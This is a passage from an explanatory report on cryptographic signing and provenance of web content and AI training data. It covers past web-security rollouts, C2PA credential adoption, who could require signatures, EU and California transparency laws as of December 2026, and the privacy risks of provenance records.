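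Certificate authorities had little reason to publish their own mistakes until browser makers required it. Chrome's developers introduced the requirement in stages. From January 2015, Chrome displayed a company's name only if the site's extended validation certificate, an expensive type that identifies the business behind a site, had been logged. From June 2016, Chrome required logging for all new Symantec certificates, and then for every publicly trusted certificate issued after 30 April 2018. Apple followed that October. Older certificates kept working. If an authority failed to log a new one, visitors saw a warning until the authority replaced it, which could take minutes.

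Web encryption spread once it became free and automatic. Until the mid-2010s, a site owner usually had to buy a certificate, install it by hand and renew it. Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015 and gave away certificates, funded by sponsors. A program on the owner's server requested and renewed them. By Let's Encrypt's figures, encrypted pages rose from 58 per cent of page loads in June 2017 to 81 per cent in February 2020.

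In 2014, Google began ranking encrypted pages slightly higher in its search results. Once certificates were free, browser makers could put more pressure on websites, and from July 2018 Chrome labelled every unencrypted page "Not secure".

### Three that stalled

Google caught the DigiNotar attack because Chrome carried its own list of the right keys for Google's sites. A 2015 standard for key pinning let any site send browsers such a list. The browser would then reject certificates with other keys until the list expired, often weeks or months later. An owner who lost the listed keys locked out returning visitors for that whole period. An intruder could also send visitors a list of the intruder's own keys and demand a ransom for them. In 2016, the web survey company Netcraft found pinning on fewer than 0.1 per cent of certificates. Chrome dropped support for it in January 2019.

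HTTP Strict Transport Security, which makes browsers use encrypted connections to a site, has stayed in use because a site owner whose encryption setup breaks can recover with any valid certificate. A publisher's policy of always signing its pages should allow the same kind of recovery by accepting any key the publisher can currently prove is its own, rather than requiring a particular one.

Signed exchanges are the closest thing the web has had to signed data. A publisher signs a page with a special type of web certificate. Any server can then deliver the page, and the browser checks the signature and shows the publisher's address. Chrome has supported them since 2019. Google gained the ability to preload search results from its own servers, and publishers got faster pages. But Mozilla judged the design harmful and Apple did not adopt it, so publishers saw no benefit when visitors used Firefox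 or Safari. Each signature also lasts at most seven days, to limit how long an outdated page can circulate, so it would expire years before the training data went out of use.

Email signing has been available for three decades, but Stransky and colleagues (2022) found that only 2.8 per cent of 81 million emails sent and received over 27 years at a German university were signed. Under S/MIME, the main standard, each user has to get a certificate and sign messages with it. The sender does this work for the benefit of the recipient, who may not notice the signature. Mail providers can't require signatures on personal mail without rejecting nearly all of it.

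Signatures by mail servers have been adopted much more widely. Under a system called DKIM, the server signs outgoing mail, and recipients' servers check the signature with a key published in the domain name system. The writer doesn't have to do anything. Since February 2024, Google and Yahoo have required DKIM from anyone who sends their users large volumes of mail. Those senders have a strong reason to comply, because they would otherwise lose many readers.

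| System | Who paid | Who gained | Who could enforce it | What a mistake cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate Transparency | Certificate authorities and log operators | Site owners and visitors | A few browser makers | A warning until the authority replaced the certificate |
| Free encryption | Sponsors and hosting companies | Site owners and visitors | Browser makers and search engines | A warning until the owner renewed the certificate |
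| Key pinning | Site owners | Site owners and visitors | Nobody | **Weeks or months of lost visitors** |
| Signed exchanges | Publishers | Google and publishers | Google, within its own search results | An outdated page for up to a week |
| Personally signed email | Senders | Recipients | Nobody | A confusing warning |
| Server-signed email | Mail providers and bulk senders | Recipients and mail providers | Google and Yahoo | Rejected mail until the sender fixed the server |

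### What signing costs a publisher

Publishers currently do the work of signing web data, but most of the benefit goes to AI developers and their users. *Building Trust in the AI Era* (Armstrong, 2025) describes how CBC/Radio-Canada, Canada's public broadcaster, tested content credentials at each stage from the camera to the website.

CBC had trouble at nearly every stage. Other tools didn't always recognise the cameras' certificates. CBC's picture library and the content networks that resize pictures for websites often lost or damaged credentials. Adobe's editing programs signed with Adobe's certificate and couldn't use CBC's. CBC built its own signing tool, but staff had to run it by hand. At two minutes a picture, a newsroom that publishes 200 pictures a day would spend nearly seven hours a day on signing. CBC hopes to automate the work when it replaces its picture library and publishing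 system. By September 2025, it had published its first images with a link to their credentials.

Even with a free certificate, a local newspaper would have to keep the signing key off its web server, sign every correction and watch a log for entries in its name. It has no team for this work. A hosting company could do it for thousands of customers, as many hosts already do with encryption. But the host would then hold the keys, and anyone who broke into its systems could sign false pages for every customer.

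A signing mistake does a publisher little harm today, since hardly anyone checks signatures. The harm would grow if AI systems and search engines began to drop unsigned pages, because a fault in a newspaper's signing system could then remove its articles from their answers.

### How many pictures have credentials

IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, a continuing survey of news sites, found credentials on 15 of 6,845 images (0.22 per cent) in its run of 1 July 2026. Four of the 15 came from IPTC's own site. Without them, the figure would be about 0.16 per cent.

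OpenAI had signed six of the images, IPTC four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. None of the signers was a camera maker or news publisher. Two images failed validation, one because its bytes had changed after signing and the other because its certificate had expired. The share of images that were signed had risen from 0.09 per cent in May, but the number had only grown from 4 to 15. With so few images signed, a checker can infer almost nothing from a missing credential.

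Camera and phone makers have adopted C2PA credentials unevenly. According to PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck*, from 2025, Leica and Nikon started adding support in 2022, and Sony and Fujifilm followed in 2024. Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones attached credentials only to pictures edited with AI, while Google's Pixel 10 phones, released later in 2025, attach them to ordinary photographs too. PetaPixel found that camera makers and news publications were each waiting for the other to adopt the system.

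Camera makers, developers of newsroom software and websites each have reason to wait for the others, because a picture's credential reaches the reader only if all three support it. If each supported credentials for 10 per cent of pictures, independently of the others, one picture in 1,000 would arrive with its credential. Doubling the share for cameras alone would raise that only to two in 1,000.

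By October 2026, equipment was less of an obstacle. Kodera (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* ("AI disinformation spreading in Ukraine"), reports from a conference in Tokyo that more of the photographs reaching broadcasters had credentials. Sony released the first camcorder to support them in 2025. Adobe's video editor could also handle them, but specialised news-editing programs couldn't. Broadcasters would also need to change their archives, video servers and encoders. Kodera recommends that broadcasters require C2PA support when they buy equipment, and measure how many credentials survive their own systems.

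On 6 October, Government Communications' *Content Credentials* (2026) announced a trial of the credentials on some of the UK government's own digital content over the following weeks. Journalists and the public can use a free tool to check whether a file came from an official channel. The announcement doesn't name the content or set a target. Still, governments are good candidates to sign their content early because they can instruct their own departments, pay with public funds and protect the kind of guidance that impostors tend to forge.

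### Who could insist on signatures

Browser makers could enforce Certificate Transparency because every secure site depended on a limited number of certificate authorities. Web data has millions of potential signers, and no single company controls how the data reaches its users. AI developers, search engines and content networks each have some of the power that browser makers had.

AI developers have the strongest motive to promote signed pages, since poisoned pages harm their models. But a developer that refused unsigned pages would lose almost all its text, while competitors could keep using it. Refusal would also put little pressure on publishers, because many already block AI crawlers and would welcome being excluded. Developers have more influence over publishers who want links in AI answers. They can also pay for signing, for example through a licence for a newspaper's archive that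 could require signed files and include the cost of signing in the fee.

Search engines have more power over publishers. In 2016, Google began reserving a prominent row of news results on phones for pages in AMP, a fast-loading format it had developed, and many publishers built AMP versions of their pages to appear there. Google dropped the AMP requirement in 2021. It could similarly reserve prominent results for signed pages, but the pill seller in the earlier ranking example can sign pages as easily as the health agency. A search engine would do better to ask for signatures only from sites it already accepts as news or health sources.

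Content networks, which deliver other companies' web pages from their own servers, are best placed to make signing cheap. The largest, Cloudflare, serves about a fifth of all websites. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025) cites a February 2025 Content Authenticity Initiative post that describes Cloudflare as the first major network to implement content credentials. Cloudflare could also sign its customers' pages by default, much as it switched on free encryption for about two million sites in September 2014. But it couldn't make signing compulsory, because customers who objected could move to another network. Its signature would also show only what the customer's server sent, which an intruder might have altered.

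Publishing software could avoid that weakness by signing an article when the editor approves it. WordPress alone runs about two fifths of all websites. If it signed articles by default, with keys kept off the web server, millions of publishers could take part without learning cryptography. Site owners got logged certificates in a similar way, without knowing about the logs.

No company can require provenance records for web pages the way Chrome required public logging of certificates. Requiring them for datasets is easier because there are far fewer suppliers. Many developers start from the same public archives and buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors. A developer could refuse unsigned deliveries from contractors now and lose little. It could also ask Common Crawl and other curators to log one root hash per release, which would take them almost no effort.

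Developers could follow Chrome's gradual approach by expecting signatures first on dataset releases and contractors' data, then from official sources such as drug regulators, and later from news publishers whose software signs automatically. A general rule for web pages would make sense only after most pages were signed.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Governments can compel companies to take part even when those companies have no commercial reason to. So far, governments have mainly regulated the output of AI systems, how platforms handle provenance data, and summaries of training data.

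In the European Union, Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires companies that supply AI systems to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. Under the revised dates given in Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems placed on the market from 2 August 2026 had to comply at once, and older ones had until 2 December. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) confirms that the amending regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, in time for the first deadline.

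The law firm COBALT says nobody has to mark content already in circulation before 2 August, and the Commission's code of practice on marking is voluntary. *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* (Kovalchuk, 2026) explains that organisations using AI systems have separate duties to disclose deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest. FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg, says fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

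The AI Act also requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and makers of older ones have until August 2027. In the Commission's template, makers list the most heavily crawled web domains but not individual pages.

A California law, AB 2013, has required similar summaries since 1 January 2026. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to stop the state from enforcing it. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* reports that the company relies on constitutional rights including free speech, and that a district court refused to suspend the law while the case continues. An appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that refusal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Lawfare notes that the ruling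 may also affect other AI transparency laws.

A separate California law covers provenance marks. *SB 1000* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) describes the state's plan to have AI content and much genuine content labelled, and to make platforms display the labels. AI companies have had to put hidden marks in images, video and audio since 2 August 2026.

The original rules let AI companies choose any marking method but required platforms to read only marks that followed a recognised standard. An amendment signed on 30 September closed this gap by requiring marks that work with industry standards. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect immediately and removed an exemption for AI systems with fewer than a million monthly users.

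Duties for large online platforms start next, on 1 January 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), platforms must detect provenance data, tell users what it shows and let them inspect it. They must also not knowingly strip standard-compliant provenance data or signatures from content, "to the extent technically feasible". TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* gives the penalty as $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately. A violation that lasted a year would cost about $1.8 million, which is not much for a large platform.

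This should help preserve the flood photograph's provenance record, but perhaps less than it seems. A platform could keep the manifest but compress the picture, so that the two no longer match. The text bans stripping but doesn't expressly require the platform to sign a new manifest for the compressed copy. From 1 January 2028, makers of cameras and other recording devices must include provenance data by default, so many more genuine pictures will start out with a record.

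| Rule | Who must comply | From |
|---|---|---|
| EU: summary of training data | Makers of new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| California: summary of training data | Developers of generative AI | 1 January 2026 |
| EU: marks on AI output, including text | Suppliers of new AI systems | 2 August 2026 |
| California: hidden marks on AI images, video and audio | Makers of generative AI systems | 2 August 2026, extended on 30 September |
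| EU: marks on AI output, including text | Suppliers of older AI systems | 2 December 2026 |
| California: show provenance data and don't strip it | Large online platforms | **1 January 2027** |
| California: provenance data by default | Makers of cameras and other recording devices | **1 January 2028** |

None of these rules requires a newspaper to sign its articles or an AI developer to check a signature. The marks on AI output could help developers filter synthetic material out of their training sets, but they don't show who wrote an unmarked article or whether someone later changed it. Provenance records for ordinary web text, the largest part of most training sets, therefore depend on voluntary signing.

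The laws may also encourage people to rely on credentials too early. Golaszewski and colleagues warn that C2PA could mislead users and policymakers if they depend on it before its makers fix its flaws.

### Why disclosure may miss its aim

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, compare training-data summaries to nutrition labels and find the same weaknesses in both. The required information may not serve the law's purpose, regulators may have no way to check it, and even accurate information may not change what companies do.

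An illustrator may want to know whether Grok trained on one of her drawings. Popular AI notes that a summary under AB 2013 might give her the name of a dataset and the dates of collection, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. She needs what Shen and colleagues call membership access, a yes-or-no answer about a particular item. The laws mostly require general descriptions, which can't give her that answer.

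Shen and colleagues point out that omissions from a summary are also very hard to detect. Auditors face the same difficulty when they try to show that a model was trained only on its declared corpus.

Lawmakers could fill part of this gap by requiring each summary to include the Merkle root of the training set, with a timestamp and an entry in a public log. The root wouldn't reveal the data, which would weaken the objection that disclosure gives away trade secrets. The illustrator, or a court, could later demand a proof about her drawing, and the developer couldn't swap in a different list without detection. But she would need an exact copy of the file that the developer collected. The developer could also have left items out of the original list, but a regulator would then have a dated, signed statement to use against the developer.

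Shen and colleagues cite research showing that most people neither understand nor use the information that disclosure laws give them. Hashes and signatures don't depend on anyone reading a label, because a program can check them and reject a bad file. But this only works if companies run the program, and current laws don't require them to.

### Privacy and exclusion

A record of where data came from can also identify a person. The human rights group WITNESS, which supports provenance standards, launched a report on this risk in July 2026. WITNESS's *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026) says the report describes seven scenarios and names journalists, human rights defenders and documentary filmmakers among the people most at risk.

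Masnick quotes the report's warning that a government could make journalists register with a national authority before their work could carry verified credentials. This would need no change to the C2PA specification. A government could also map a photographer's movements by collecting the times, places and device numbers from months of her pictures, even if no single file exposed her. A public log with an entry for every file could make this easier by keeping those details permanently in one place.

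In *Due Diligence Actions*, C2PA replies that its system requires no sensitive information, allows anonymous signing and lets people remove details. But removal isn't always complete. Kaye and Dixon cite a warning in C2PA's own assessment of potential harms that someone may still be able to use a watermark or fingerprint to find an earlier version of a manifest in a database.

Cryptography offers stronger protection. In *Privacy for C2PA signers*, Paquin (2026) considers a photographer who wants to show that she works for a news agency without revealing which of its photographers she is. The agency also wants to be unable to identify her, in case a government forces it to name her. A group signature can prove that a member of a group signed without showing which one. Some versions also hide the signer's identity from the group's manager, in this case the agency.

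These methods protect people only if products use them. In the WITNESS scenario, the filmmaker's software attached her name by default, and the setting to turn this off was in a menu she had never opened. California's rules for 2027 provide some protection because they don't require platforms to keep or display personal information. For AI data, the simplest safeguard is for the newspaper to sign as an organisation, since a developer who wants to know where an article came from rarely needs the reporter's or photographer's name.

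That doesn't help people who have no organisation behind them. Kaye and Dixon point out that C2PA treats a missing or broken record as a possible sign of untrustworthy changes, which counts against anyone whose camera or software doesn't support the standard. They also note that a seat on C2PA's steering committee costs 27,000 dollars, and that only members at this level can approve final specifications. A small publisher can sign its pages without a seat, but the price affects who writes the rules.

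Critics have had some influence inside C2PA. WITNESS is a member, and C2PA drew on its work for the harms assessment. WITNESS's *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards* (2025) calls for standards bodies to build human rights and civil society participation into their governance.

Stronger enforcement would make exclusion worse. The history of web encryption suggests it would be fairer to provide free certificates and automatic signing before search engines or AI companies give signed pages any advantage. Chrome began to label all unencrypted pages "Not secure" only after certificates were free. Some witnesses would still have good reason not to sign, so crawlers and search systems would need to keep accepting unsigned material and judge it by other evidence.
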